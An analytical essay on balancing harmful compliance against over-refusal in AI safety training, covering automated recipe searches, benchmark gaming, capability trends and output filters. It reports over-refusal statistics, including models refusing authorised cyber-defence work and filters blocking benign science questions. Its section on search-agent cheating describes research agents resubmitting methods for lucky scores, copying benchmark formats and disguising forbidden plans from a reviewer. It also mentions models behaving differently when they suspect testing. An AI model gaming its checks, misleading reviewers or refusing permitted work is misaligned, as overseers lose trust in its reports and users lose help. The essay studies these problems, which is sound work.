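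With the new design, attack success was 14% on H-CoT, down from 82% for the original Safin-1, and 32.1% on X-Teaming, down from 64.8%. ReSI alone had lowered Safin-1's rates to 6% on H-CoT and 43.4% on X-Teaming, so the new design did better on X-Teaming but worse on H-CoT, where the difference was four requests. The team says benign compliance was largely preserved.

Removing knowledge from a model is a third way to lower harmful compliance, besides making it refuse more or making it better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. A model that doesn't know how to make a toxin can't help much with making one, even if an attacker gets past its refusals. But a vaccine researcher may get a vague or wrong answer, which wouldn't raise the over-refusal rate because it isn't a refusal.

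### Automated researchers that climb one number

Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), gave the search much more freedom. Their automated researchers are copies of Claude Opus 4.8 that can invent training methods as well as adjust them. Five work in parallel on one type of failure for up to 48 hours:

1. Four other agents first survey the literature.
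2. Each researcher reads the survey and the results so far, proposes a method and describes it in a short paper before seeing any results.
3. A monitor checks the code. It forbids benchmark data and training on the outputs of a stronger model.
4. The method trains a small model for about 30 minutes on one GPU.
5. A separate program scores the model and adds the method to a shared leaderboard.

For each benchmark, the program calculates how much of the possible improvement the method achieved:

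headroom closed = (score after training − score before) ÷ (1 − score before)

If a model resists 40% of attacks before training and 80% afterwards, the method has closed 67% of the gap to 100%. The search maximizes the geometric mean of this fraction over three to five benchmarks, so a method scores zero if there is even one it doesn't improve. The search also rejects any model that is clearly worse than the original at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

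In the jailbreak run, the researchers scored 152 methods on Phi-4-mini. The best closed 67% of the headroom, compared with about 10% for the best of seven ideas from human researchers. Across ten types of failure, the best methods closed between 26% (sycophancy) and 96% (reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in how its work is scored). The top method beat the untrained model on a hidden benchmark for every type of failure, and improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large.

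The comparison with humans favors the agents. The 28 human researchers, who covered seven of the ten failures, had up to eight hours per idea and no chance to test or revise it, while the agents usually got about 150 attempts per failure. Taking the best of so many noisy scores also slightly overstates the agents' performance, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. They found cheating in 2.4% of the agents' attempts and excluded those attempts.

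The score that the researchers optimized did not include over-refusal. The main description of the experiment mentions only the capability filter. An appendix about later jailbreak runs describes the over-refusal limits as "unchanged", which suggests, but does not confirm, that the main run had them too. Chen and colleagues give no over-refusal rate for the method that closed 67%.

The jailbreak researchers mostly combined safety fine-tuning with edits to the model's refusal direction. In the experiments described earlier, such edits made models refuse both harmful and benign prompts more often, so some of the 67% could come from models refusing more prompts overall. The filter is also fairly loose, since only a drop of roughly 11 to 13 points reliably fails it. The winning jailbreak method passed despite losing about 10 to 12 points on instruction following.

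If the geometric mean had included over-refusal, a method that stopped every attack but left over-refusal unchanged would have scored zero, because the formula rewards improvement. Over-refusal makes more sense as a limit, because developers usually want to keep it from getting worse.

In the later jailbreak runs, which certainly had the over-refusal limit, separate teams each tried to improve results on one benchmark. On HarmBench, methods that broke the limit closed 80.1% of the headroom and those that met it closed 28.6%. On StrongREJECT, another set of harmful requests, the figures were 95.2% and 43.1%. Without the limit, the leaderboard would have favoured models that refuse almost everything, such as one rejected model that answered only 6% of the benign requests when the minimum was 58%.

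Two longer runs show the same conflict on larger models. Twelve researchers spent a week on each model, trying to improve ten safety measures at once. An automated auditor held 548 conversations with every candidate, and a judge rated the model's behaviour. The score was the share of measures that improved, multiplied by the geometric mean of the headroom closed on those measures. The judge also rated over-refusal from 1 (none) to 10, and a candidate's rating could not be higher than the untrained model's.

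On GLM-4-32B, the best accepted model scored 21.6 and the best rejected one scored 48.0. The rejected model closed 43% of the headroom on helping with harmful tasks, compared with 9% for the accepted one, but its over-refusal rating was 1.87 instead of 1.05. Of 73 rejections, 69 involved over-refusal.

On Qwen2.5-72B, the limit made a more doubtful decision:

| Candidate | Safety score | Over-refusal rating | 95% interval | Result |
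|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best accepted model | 38.66 | 1.015 | 1.004–1.030 | Passed |
| Best model rejected for over-refusal alone | 42.81 | 1.034 | 1.011–1.061 | Failed |

A model fails if its whole interval is above 1.005. The winner passed by 0.001. The two intervals overlap so much that the models may not differ in over-refusal, and a frontier would have kept both models. The ratings also come from conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, so they may miss refusals of ordinary requests.

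Chen and colleagues also tried the approach on a production model. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, with a limit on over-refusal. After more than 50 attempts in about 60 hours, the best version had closed 65% of the safety gap. The released Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full training, closed 72% of it on the same audit.

### Frontier or single number: the missing comparison

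Harmful compliance and over-refusal can guide a search together. Three of the four systems optimized one measure and put limits on the others, while in MOSAIC a language model weighed the scores without a fixed rule. None of the searches used a frontier to decide what to keep, although Zhang and colleagues plotted one, Dou and Yang reported one, and Zheng and colleagues named their gate after one.

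The choice of which rate to limit can change the outcome completely. Take the original Qwen3.6-27B and its versions from A3 and MAGIC, the attacker-based training system from the Ministral comparison:

| Version of Qwen | Over-refusal | Attack success (WildJailbreak) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.0% | 11.05% |
| A3 | 8.4% | 4.55% |
| MAGIC | 8.0% | 0.40% |

A3's rule excludes the original model because its attack success rate exceeds 5%, and selects MAGIC, which has the lower over-refusal rate of the two trained versions. ReSI's rule allows an over-refusal rate of at most 7%, three percentage points above the original's, so it excludes both trained versions and keeps the original.

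The case for a single number is that Chen and colleagues used one to rank hundreds of very different methods, and the best methods held up on hidden tests. But their over-refusal limits rejected many of the highest-scoring models, so a safety score needs either a limit or a second term for over-refusal. The case for a frontier is that it could keep candidates like the rejected Qwen2.5-72B model, which a developer might well have preferred, and that separate rates help developers choose repairs. Neither argument is evidence that one rule finds better recipes than the other.

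Measuring the effect of the selection rule would require running the same search under different rules with an equal training budget. None of these papers reports such a comparison. A3 had 30 attempts against five for its random baseline, and MOSAIC had five against one. Chen and colleagues' rejected models come closest, but they show only which candidates a limit removes, not what the search would have found under another rule.

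The experiment would be fairly simple. A team could take one starting model and one agent that proposes recipes, and run four versions of the search:

- picking recipes at random
- minimising a weighted sum of the two rates
- minimising harmful compliance with a limit on over-refusal
- maximising hypervolume, as a frontier rule

Each version would get 30 training runs, and the team would repeat each search ten times to separate the effect of the rule from luck, for a total of 1,200 training runs. MOSAIC's five rounds took about 2.2 hours on four GPUs, so at a similar rate the whole experiment would need roughly 2,100 GPU-hours, which is a lot for a student but very little for a company that trains large models.

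Fifty benign prompts would be far too few, because at an over-refusal rate of 5%, the standard error is about 3 points with 50 prompts and 0.7 points with 1,000. The final test would need prompts that no search had used for selection.

The team should also fix several weights in advance, such as 0.1, 1 and 10 points of harmful compliance per point of over-refusal. It would then pick the best model from each search at every weight, so that no rule is judged only by its own standard. The weighted-sum search will probably win at the weight it used, so the important result is how much it loses by at the others. The frontier is worth the extra trouble if that loss is large. If it is small, developers can use a single number, store both rates and change the weight later.

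## What a search can exploit in the two rates

A recipe can lower both measured rates without making the model any better, and every selection rule described so far would count that as an improvement. A search that tries hundreds of recipes will probably find some like this, even if nobody intends it, because it selects recipes only by their scores.

### Learning the look of the benign test

The easiest way to lower an over-refusal rate is to train on prompts that resemble the test. López-Ávila and colleagues built a training set called FakeHarm, with 11,955 harmless prompts that sound dangerous. About three quarters of them belong to the ten safe prompt types in XSTest, such as figures of speech and private details of fictional characters, and the rest belong to eight other types. Training on FakeHarm sharply reduced over-refusal on XSTest, the only general over-refusal test in the experiment.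 The model may have become better at recognising harmless requests in general, or only the kinds that XSTest contains.

López-Ávila and colleagues list the types openly, and nothing suggests they were trying to game the test. A search would still get the same lower number and so keep the recipe.

Another of their experiments shows how little such training can carry over. They added 5,000 benign political prompts to the training data, each written as the harmless counterpart of a harmful one. They then tested the models on 1,539 new pairs from the same kind of generator, and on XSTest:

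| Model | Benign prompts refused, new pairs | Harmful prompts refused, new pairs | Over-refusal, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 53.0% → 4.6% | 90.6% → 87.8% | 13.2% → 13.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 82.0% → 28.7% | 85.3% → 81.0% | 18.0% → 19.2% |

The estimated d for Qwen rises from about 1.2 to more than 2.8 on the new pairs but doesn't change on XSTest. The recipe does improve results on political questions, as López-Ávila and colleagues intended, but a search that generated its own benign test this way would wrongly count the recipe as a large general improvement.

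Even without this kind of training, a model can do well on one benign test and badly on another. In the audit by Al Hasan and Biswas, Airavata refused 40.70% of OR-Bench's benign prompts and 50.04% of ToxiGen's, but apparently only 7 of the 250 in XSTest. A developer who used XSTest alone would conclude that Airavata rarely over-refuses.

*SSP-Bench* compared existing tests with newly generated prompts. Over-refusal on the new prompts correlated strongly with OR-Bench (between 0.6 and 0.8, depending on the correlation measure) but weakly and negatively with XSTest (−0.163). Some models changed rank by as many as seven places, including GPT-4o, which dropped from third to tenth. Part of the agreement with OR-Bench may come from a shared style, since language models wrote both sets of prompts. XSTest can't correlate strongly with anything if most models get nearly perfect scores on it. In *ORFuzz*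 (2025), three of the five models refused none of XSTest's safe prompts. XSTest can still detect a recipe that makes a model refuse 74% of its safe prompts, but it can no longer rank two good recipes.

The obvious remedy is to test on benign prompts that the search has never seen and that were written in a different way. Using several existing benchmarks is an easy first step. When Chen and colleagues let their automated researchers optimise for only one benchmark, the improvement didn't generalise.

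Fresh prompts are also easy to produce, because a language model can write them. Checking that they are harmless is harder. In *ORFuzz*, people judged prompts from two supposedly benign sets. The share who considered a prompt toxic ranged from 0% to 60% for XSTest, and from 5% to 97.5% for OR-Bench. If almost everyone thinks a prompt is toxic, a model that learns to answer it lowers its measured over-refusal rate by becoming more harmful. So people have to check at least a sample, and they won't always agree. If the prompts change between rounds, scores from those rounds also can't be compared unless the developer runs the old candidates on the new prompts.

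A different drawback of a hidden test is that the developer can't use it to make decisions, because each time they pick a recipe by its score, the score becomes a little less trustworthy. Chen and colleagues hid one benchmark from their agents but used it to choose which of the leading methods to try on larger models. They treat it as validation data for that purpose and rely on a separate audit, which they didn't use for any selection, as the real test.

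### Empty compliance

An answer can avoid every sign of refusal and still be useless. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) uses the term "partial compliance" for answers that give general information about the subject without specific guidance or refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry". For example, a user might ask how to remove a malicious program that restarts after every reboot and get a paragraph about the importance of antivirus software and regular updates.

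A vague answer to a harmless request counts as a success under the over-refusal rate, and the same answer to a harmful request counts as a success under the harmful-compliance rate. A model that gave vague answers to everyone would therefore have an over-refusal rate of 0% and a harmful-compliance rate close to 0%. It would be on or near the Pareto frontier of almost any set of candidates, even though it can't tell a harmful request from a harmless one.

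Whether a search gets away with this depends on how it labels responses:

- Lu and colleagues report the share of benign prompts that get "substantive, non-refusal responses", but they use a filter for rejection words, which can't tell whether an answer has any substance.
- A guard model that labels content as safe or unsafe is worse still on benign prompts, because, as *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) points out, a refusal is safe content.
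- *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) instructs its judge model to count polite redirections as refusals. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) uses OR-Bench's judge instructions, which have a separate label for indirect refusals, and counts those as well.
- *Refusal Steering* (2025) goes furthest. If the user asks about a controversy and the model responds with general praise or a pointer to official channels, its judge has to call that a refusal.

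The same evasive answer could count as a success under the first method and a failure under the last. A search that uses word matching is especially vulnerable, since a recipe can lower the measured refusal rate just by teaching the model to decline in unusual words.

Vague answers can also be unsafe. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) sorted responses to dual-use prompts by how much help they gave. Its judges labelled more than half of the general, non-operational answers unsafe, about the same share as for direct answers. So the imaginary model that answers everyone vaguely might not reach a harmful-compliance rate of zero, at least with a strict judge. This gives some protection against the shortcut, but only if the harmful test set contains dual-use prompts.

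A better remedy is to measure how useful the answers are. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) grades the helpfulness of safe answers from 1 to 4. In its controlled experiments, training on safe completions raised this score slightly on benign and dual-use prompts and by more than a full point on malicious ones. The harmful-compliance and over-refusal rates would not have shown this largest improvement, because a flat refusal and a useful safe answer to a malicious prompt both count as successes.

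Grading only the safe answers creates a small loophole. If a recipe makes the model answer difficult questions unsafely, those questions drop out of the average grade, which may then go up. In a search, it would be safer to average over all benign prompts and give refusals and unsafe answers the lowest grade.

For harmful compliance, *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) treats refusal as an intermediate signal. It separately scores how far a response legitimises the harmful aim and how far the response enables it. A response that opens with a refusal but then gives the instructions can therefore still count as a violation.

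Using four grades requires more judging and makes it less reliable. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* used only two labels, and running the same judge again on the same responses still moved the rates by about one percentage point. Four grades leave more room for disagreement, and in a specialist field the judge has to know enough to distinguish a useful answer from a confident, empty one.

### People and fields outside the test

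A rate is an average over the prompts in the test, so a recipe can make a model much worse in a field that the test barely covers without changing the rate much. OR-Bench, for example, sorts its prompts into ten categories, such as privacy, violence and harassment, and has none for cybersecurity. If 2% of a benign test concerned computer security and a new recipe made the model refuse 44% of those prompts, the overall rate would rise by less than one percentage point.

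A refusal rate of 44% is realistic for some security work. Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, analysed 2,390 real requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. All the requests came from defenders with permission to do what they were doing. The models refused 12.2% of them:

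| Model or task | Requests refused |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 6.6% |
| System hardening (making a system harder to attack) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

The models refused 30.5% of requests with words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of the others. Surprisingly, they also refused more often when users said they had permission (21.8% against 11.6%), and they refused half of the requests that had both an attack word and a claim of permission. When Campbell and colleagues removed the claims of permission and kept the technical request, refusals fell from 21.8% to 13.7%, so the claims themselves probably cause some of the refusals. People may also mention permission mainly when they ask for something risky. Attackers often pretend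 to have permission, and safety training may have trained the models to treat any mention of it as suspicious.

The models date from 2024, so current systems may behave differently. The measurement is also rough, because Campbell and colleagues counted refusals by searching for phrases typical of them. One of these, "could be used for", can easily appear in a helpful answer about an attack tool. In a hand-checked sample of 200 responses, the search flagged 50% as refusals, while annotators marked only 35%. Campbell and colleagues therefore call their rates upper bounds.

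That may be wrong for the overall rate. The search flagged only 12.2% of all responses, so the sample almost certainly contained extra refusals. If half the sample came from flagged responses and half from the rest, the published agreement figures imply that about 65% of the flagged responses were real refusals and that the search missed a refusal in about 5% of the others. The overall rate would then be about 12%, almost the same as before, because the missed refusals offset the false alarms. The rate for system hardening would fall to about 31%, which is still very high.

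Vague answers also complicate these data. The paper defines a category for generic guidance without actionable details and says the 12.2% includes it. But *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026) says such answers are additional to the 12.2% and gives no figure for them. Either way, a search for refusal phrases would miss most of them, so the share of defenders who got no real help was probably higher than 12.2%.

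Biology has the same problem, with even larger differences between models. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) contains 47 protein-design tasks, each in three versions that differ in how dangerous the target protein or its source organism is. Refusal rates on the same prompts ranged from 0.1% to 94.6% across 19 models. On the most dangerous versions, half of the 18 frontier models hedged but partly helped, which a simple refusal rate doesn't capture. Grok 4.20 was best at distinguishing the dangerous versions from the harmless ones, although six models refused more often.

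Of the strict refusals from Anthropic's models, 99.8% carried the same policy code, so Weidener and colleagues attribute the high refusal rate to the company's service rather than the models' training. A search over training recipes would neither cause nor detect this kind of over-refusal.

Averages can also hide differences between demographic groups. Al Hasan and Biswas found that Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.61% of all benign ToxiGen prompts but 16.32% of those about Jewish people and 11.52% of those about Latinos. In one example, Llama-3-8B refused a user who wrote only that they loved their people and were proud to be Jewish.

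On the harmful side, Airavata complied with 8.99% of toxic prompts about mental disability, compared with 4.22% overall. It is the only one of the 22 models in Al Hasan and Biswas's appendix with a clearly higher rate for mental disability than for every other group, and no model has its highest rate for physical disability. DeepSeek-R1-7B has its lowest rate of all 13 groups for mental disability (0.05%) and its highest for Jewish people (0.59%). These figures don't support Al Hasan and Biswas's conclusion that models in general protect disabled people less well. The least protected group differs from model to model, so a developer can't check one group and assume that the others are fine.

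The remedy is to report both rates for every group and field, which requires many more prompts. To measure an over-refusal rate of 5% to within two percentage points, a developer needs about 450 benign prompts. Thirteen groups need almost 6,000, plus the harmful prompts. Even if none of the 13 groups has got worse, testing each separately at the usual 5% significance level has a 49% chance of flagging at least one, so a strict limit for every group would reject many good recipes. A breakdown also misses any field that nobody thought to include. System hardening was one such field until someone collected requests from people who do it. Samples of real traffic are the best protection against such gaps, if the developer has them and is allowed to read them.

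### Cheating by the search agent

In all of these cases, the search can be completely honest. An agent that designs recipes can also break the rules on purpose. Chen and colleagues used a monitor to read the records of 1,601 attempts by their automated researchers, including the agents' written reasoning. Claude Opus 4.8 then reviewed every suspicious case in full. They confirmed cheating in 39 attempts, or 2.4%, and excluded them. Some attempts fall under more than one type:

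- In 26 attempts, the agent submitted an unchanged method again and hoped for a luckier score. One agent called this "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model".
- In 10, it wrote training data that copied the format of a benchmark.
- In 8, it tried to mislead the program that reviews proposals, for example by disguising a forbidden plan.

None of the 39 became a reported result. Only one reached the top three on its leaderboard, and it was a lucky repeat of a method that already worked.

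The second type is a deliberate version of the first shortcut in this section. In one case, the agent copied IFEval, an instruction-following test that the search used as a limit rather than a target. An agent would have just as much reason to copy an over-refusal test used as a limit. If it learns that its recipes keep failing XSTest, imitating XSTest is the quickest way to get them to pass.

The figure of 2.4% covers only the cheating that Chen and colleagues caught. The agents often described their plans openly, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection. An agent that did try could probably hide more of its cheating. The reviewer was also the same model as the agents, so it may have missed tricks that another model would catch.

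A search can exploit noise in the scores by repeating runs, and over-refusal scores are especially noisy. When López-Ávila and colleagues trained the same recipes twice with different random seeds, over-refusal on XSTest differed by up to 8 percentage points, while the unsafe-response rate differed by at most 2.3. An agent could get a bad recipe past an over-refusal limit without cheating, just by training it again.

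The same luck improves the best score in an honest search. If scores vary with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten identical runs will on average look about 1.5 points better than it is, and the best of 150 about 2.6 points better. The effect is the same whether the agent repeats one recipe 150 times or tries 150 equally good recipes, so banning repeats removes only part of the problem.

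The remedy is to train the finalists again with new seeds and score them on prompts that the search hasn't used. In Chen and colleagues' setup, the search takes 75 GPU-hours (150 attempts of 30 minutes each), and training five finalists three more times would add only 7.5, or 10%. The final numbers will usually look worse than the ones on the leaderboard.

### Are two rates harder to game than one?

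The harmful-compliance and over-refusal rates pull in opposite directions, so it seems natural that a search would find it harder to cheat on both. This is true for the crudest shortcuts, but less so for the others. The table shows the rates that four imaginary models would get:

| Imaginary model | Harmful compliance | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 0% | 100% |
| Answers everything in full | 100% | 0% |
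| Gives everyone a vague answer | Close to 0% | 0% |
| Answers only prompts that resemble the benign test | Close to 0% | Close to 0% |

Measuring both rates rules out models that refuse everything or answer everything, which matters in practice. In later experiments by Chen and colleagues, the over-refusal limits excluded many of the candidates that looked safest, and López-Ávila and colleagues unintentionally produced a model that refused indiscriminately.

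A search can still exploit the two rates in two ways when they are targeted together. The first is to rely on superficial differences between the harmful and benign prompts. A model that fully answers benign prompts must respond differently to harmful ones to do well on both rates, but it can tell them apart by any difference between the two sets, including the style of the prompts. Contrast pairs such as those in XSTest make this much harder. The second is to give vague answers, which contrast pairs don't prevent because the model doesn't need to distinguish between the prompts.

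Setting limits on both rates also gives some protection against luck. Suppose a bad candidate has a 10% chance of passing each of two independent limits. It will pass both only 1% of the time. But if a search tries 150 such candidates, there is a 78% chance that at least one passes both.

The two rates together are clearly better than either alone, but helpfulness needs to be measured alongside them throughout the search. If vague answers win every round, all the finalists will be vague, and a check at the end can only reject them all when the search is already over. Most of the other checks can wait until only a few finalists remain, when it is practical to use fresh prompts and new seeds and to separate the results by group.

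## How the frontier shifts with capability

Most of the automated searches ran on small models because small models are cheap to train, but a large developer needs a training recipe for its most capable model. That model may be better at telling harmful requests from benign ones, which would lower both rates, although some requests contain too little information for any model to tell what the sender wants. Its harmful answers can also do more damage, which is a reason to make it stricter and accept more over-refusal. So a rise in over-refusal from one model generation to the next doesn't by itself show that training got worse.

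### Do smarter models make fewer errors of both kinds?

Alongside its Safety Index, Artificial Analysis plotted the index and the refusal rate on harmful requests against its measure of model intelligence. A rise in either plot would not by itself show that capability improves safety. The refusal rate would also rise with intelligence if developers simply made their smarter models stricter. The index could too, because it gives refusals of harmful requests more weight than answers to harmless ones. For example, if refusals had a weight of 70%, a model that refused 10 percentage points more of the harmful requests and answered 20 points fewer of the harmless ones would still gain a point on the index.

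Filters could also create an upward slope, because only the proprietary models have them in these tests. If those models are also the more capable ones, they will look safer partly because of the filters. A plot of both error rates for open models alone would be better evidence.

Al Hasan and Biswas tested only open models and found that refusal and compliance rates vary less within a model family than between families. On ToxiGen, Llama models from Llama-2-7B to Llama-3.1-8B kept harmful compliance below 0.12% but still refused many benign prompts. Qwen models refused few benign prompts in every generation, and their harmful compliance fell slightly. Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that a developer's post-training goals matter more than scale.

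The evidence for this is suggestive at best. The differences between families weren't statistically significant (p = 0.07 for over-refusal and 0.14 for harmful compliance), and the Llama models are almost the same size, so the comparison mostly tests differences between generations. The audit's OR-Bench results allow a better test of size. Qwen-2.5-32B refused 0.17% of the benign prompts, compared with 0.80% for Qwen-2.5-7B, or about 500 fewer refusals, which is too many to attribute to chance. Harmful compliance also fell, but by only one response.

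A model family can stay about as strict across sizes while its larger models perform better. The developer's choices would mainly determine how strict the models are, while greater capability would mainly help them tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

### Both rates in successive system cards

A system card is a developer's report on a new model and its safety tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 gives both rates for five recent models on the same prompts, which cover 16 policy areas in seven languages. The table below shows the published harmless response rates as harmful-compliance rates. It also includes two older models that Anthropic tested in 2025 on an earlier set of prompts. Within each group, the models are roughly in order of capability.

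| Model | Test set and setting | Harmful compliance | Over-refusal | Estimated d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 | 2025 set | 2.73% | 0.05% | 5.2 |
| Opus 4.1 | 2025 set | 1.24% | 0.08% | 5.4 |
| Sonnet 5 | 2026 set, no system prompt | 3.33% | 0.59% | 4.4 |
| Opus 5 | 2026 set, no system prompt | 3.66% | 0.09% | 4.9 |
| Mythos 5 | 2026 set, no system prompt | 2.91% | 0.03% | 5.3 |
| Fable 5 | 2026 set, no system prompt | 3.06% | 0.01% | 5.6 |
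| Fable 5.1 | 2026 set, no system prompt | 5.33% | 0% | – |
| Sonnet 5 | 2026 set, claude.ai prompt | 0.80% | 1.54% | 4.6 |
| Opus 5 | 2026 set, claude.ai prompt | 1.46% | 0.47% | 4.8 |
| Fable 5 | 2026 set, claude.ai prompt | 0.46% | 0.59% | 5.1 |
| Fable 5.1 | 2026 set, claude.ai prompt | 0.47% | 0.34% | 5.3 |

On the 2026 set, discrimination rises with capability in both settings. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 are the same model with different safeguards, and Anthropic ran these tests without the extra safeguards, so the 0.3 gap between their estimates is noise. The gap between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 may also be noise. The gap between Sonnet 5 and the Fable models is larger and appears in both settings.

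Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 doesn't fit the trend well. Its harmful-compliance rate is 2.3 points higher than Fable 5's, and Fable 5's over-refusal rate was already so close to zero that it had little room to fall. Fable 5.1 also did worse than Opus 5, and Anthropic attributes most of that gap to questions about illegal drugs. The model tended to refuse the explicit request and then give related practical details. In one case, it refused to name an injection dose but explained how to inject more safely. The grading is deliberately strict, and a doctor might consider some of these answers good advice.

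The claude.ai system prompt cut Fable 5.1's harmful compliance to 0.47% and raised over-refusal only to 0.34%. For Opus 5, the prompt changed both rates but barely changed d, which fits Gupta and Tanwisuth's finding that system prompts mostly change strictness.

The scores in the table don't form a single series, because Anthropic regularly updates its tests and older models' scores change when it does. Opus 4.1 appears to discriminate about as well as Fable 5.1, but probably only because the 2025 prompts were easier. Extending the trend back to Opus 4.1 would require running it on the 2026 prompts.

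The benign prompts are also too easy to show much about over-refusal. Opus 4 refused 0.05% of them and Opus 4.1 refused 0.08%, with margins of error as large as the rates. In a later system card, Anthropic added experimental tests with harder requests. OpenAI scores unsafe answers and over-refusals on both a standard set and a harder "challenge" set.

More specialised tests don't always show improvement on both rates. Anthropic found that on cybersecurity tasks in Claude Code, its coding tool, Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more benign ones, so at least part of the change came from the new model being stricter overall.

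OpenAI's figures for GPT-6 Astra leave the same question open. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests on a set of cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and credits new training techniques. Under the signal-detection model, if OpenAI had only made the model stricter, a 1% over-refusal rate on comparable benign requests would have risen to about 12%. A much smaller rise would mean that Astra is better at telling harmful requests from benign ones, so readers need the over-refusal rate to interpret the 91.5%.

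More capable models may also behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 expressed this suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes it harder to predict how they will behave in real use. A model that is more careful during tests would have a lower harmful-compliance rate in tests than in real use.

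### Reasoning before answering

Greater capability could help a model distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones through better reasoning. Working through a request before answering can reveal that "kill" refers to a computer process, or that a story is a cover for a recipe for explosives.

OpenAI introduced a training method called deliberative alignment in December 2024. The method first fine-tunes models on examples in which the reasoning cites the relevant parts of OpenAI's written safety policy, then uses reinforcement learning, with a judge model given the policy, to reward good answers. OpenAI reported that its reasoning models became harder to jailbreak and refused fewer benign requests, which a change in strictness alone can't explain.

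Some later results weakly support the same conclusion. Anthropic found that Opus 4.1 refused 0.04% of benign requests with extended thinking and 0.13% in standard mode. For Opus 4, the rates were 0.01% and 0.09%. The margins of error overlap for both models.

Other results show that reasoning alone isn't enough. In Al Hasan and Biswas's audit, DeepSeek-R1-7B, a small model trained to imitate a larger model's reasoning, gave far more harmful answers than Qwen-2.5-7B, which doesn't reason before answering. This fits Kim and Kumar's view that a model's response is often determined before it reasons.

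Reasoning also gives attackers a new target. Before ReSI's training, Safin-1 resisted nearly all of the ordinary disguised requests in WildJailbreak but few of the H-CoT attacks, which are aimed at the reasoning.

Reasoning probably helps a model tell harmful requests from harmless ones when training rewards the model for using it to judge requests. There is less reason to expect this from a model that has only learned to reason about mathematics.

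### Higher stakes make the best model stricter

Suppose a new model discriminates exactly as well as the old one, but a harmful answer from it does ten times as much damage. The frontier hasn't moved, but the best point on it has. In the signal-detection model, the threshold with the lowest total cost is:

t = d ÷ 2 + ln(w) ÷ d

Here w is the weight on over-refusal from the cost formula. If each harmful answer does ten times as much damage, w falls to a tenth of its previous value:

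| Discrimination (d) | Damage per harmful answer | w | Best threshold | Over-refusal | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1.50 | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| 3 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.73 | 23.2% | 1.2% |
| 3 | 100 | 0.01 | −0.04 | 51.4% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 2.00 | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 4 | 10 | 0.1 | 1.42 | 7.7% | 0.5% |
| 4 | 100 | 0.01 | 0.85 | 19.8% | 0.1% |

With d = 3, a tenfold increase in damage raises the best over-refusal rate from 6.7% to 23.2%. If d also rises to 4, the best rate is 7.7%, so users would see slightly more refusals than at the start even though the new model is much better at telling harmful requests from benign ones. To keep over-refusal at 6.7%, d would have to rise to about 4.1.

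The damage from harmful compliance can grow quickly with capability in some fields. Anthropic asked three models to turn known crashes in the Firefox browser into working exploits, without the browser's usual sandbox. Opus 5 succeeded in 52.4% of trials, Mythos 5 in 88.4% and Mythos 5.1 in 98%. A request for such an exploit is more dangerous when the model can write it, but greater capability adds hardly any danger to a request for an insulting limerick. The extra strictness should therefore apply only to fields where capability raises the damage.

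### Claude Fable 5 and its filters

Anthropic faced this problem in June 2026, when it released Claude Fable 5 to the public. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*, the model has the same hacking abilities as Claude Mythos, which Anthropic had decided in April not to make generally available. Anthropic added strict filters to Fable 5.

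These filters are system safeguards, separate from safety training. A training recipe changes the model itself, while a filter watches the conversation and can stop the model from answering. Anthropic describes the cyber filter for Fable 5.1, which has two stages:

1. A probe, a small and cheap detector, reads the model's internal activations in every conversation and flags anything related to cybersecurity.
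2. A separate language model examines the flagged conversations. Its verdict and the probe's together determine whether to block.

The design follows Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, which are filters trained on examples of what a written set of rules allows and forbids. For the cyber version, Anthropic collected harmful exchanges, rewrote them to resemble likely jailbreaks, and kept adding new attacks from automated red teamers.

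Shortly after Fable 5 launched, a reporter for Understanding AI asked it "What is protein?" and triggered the filter. A day or so later, the same question got a normal answer. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, from deeplearning.ai, reports that the testing company Vals AI found a refusal rate of nearly 100% on biology and cybersecurity questions.

Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, and the filter had flagged ordinary science questions.

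Most users saw much less of this. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's early figure that more than 95% of sessions triggered no filter. But if 5% of sessions triggered one and only one session in 1,000 was harmful, at least 98% of the affected sessions were benign. (Anthropic blocks some legitimate dual-use work on purpose, so it wouldn't count all of these as mistakes.)

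Fable 5's trained model, in contrast, refused only 0.01% of benign requests in the system card's tests, which leave the filters out. The two figures use different prompts and units, but they show why a developer has to measure training and filters separately. If the model and the filter make independent errors, the combined rates are:

- Harmful compliance = h_model × h_filter
- Over-refusal = 1 − (1 − o_model) × (1 − o_filter)

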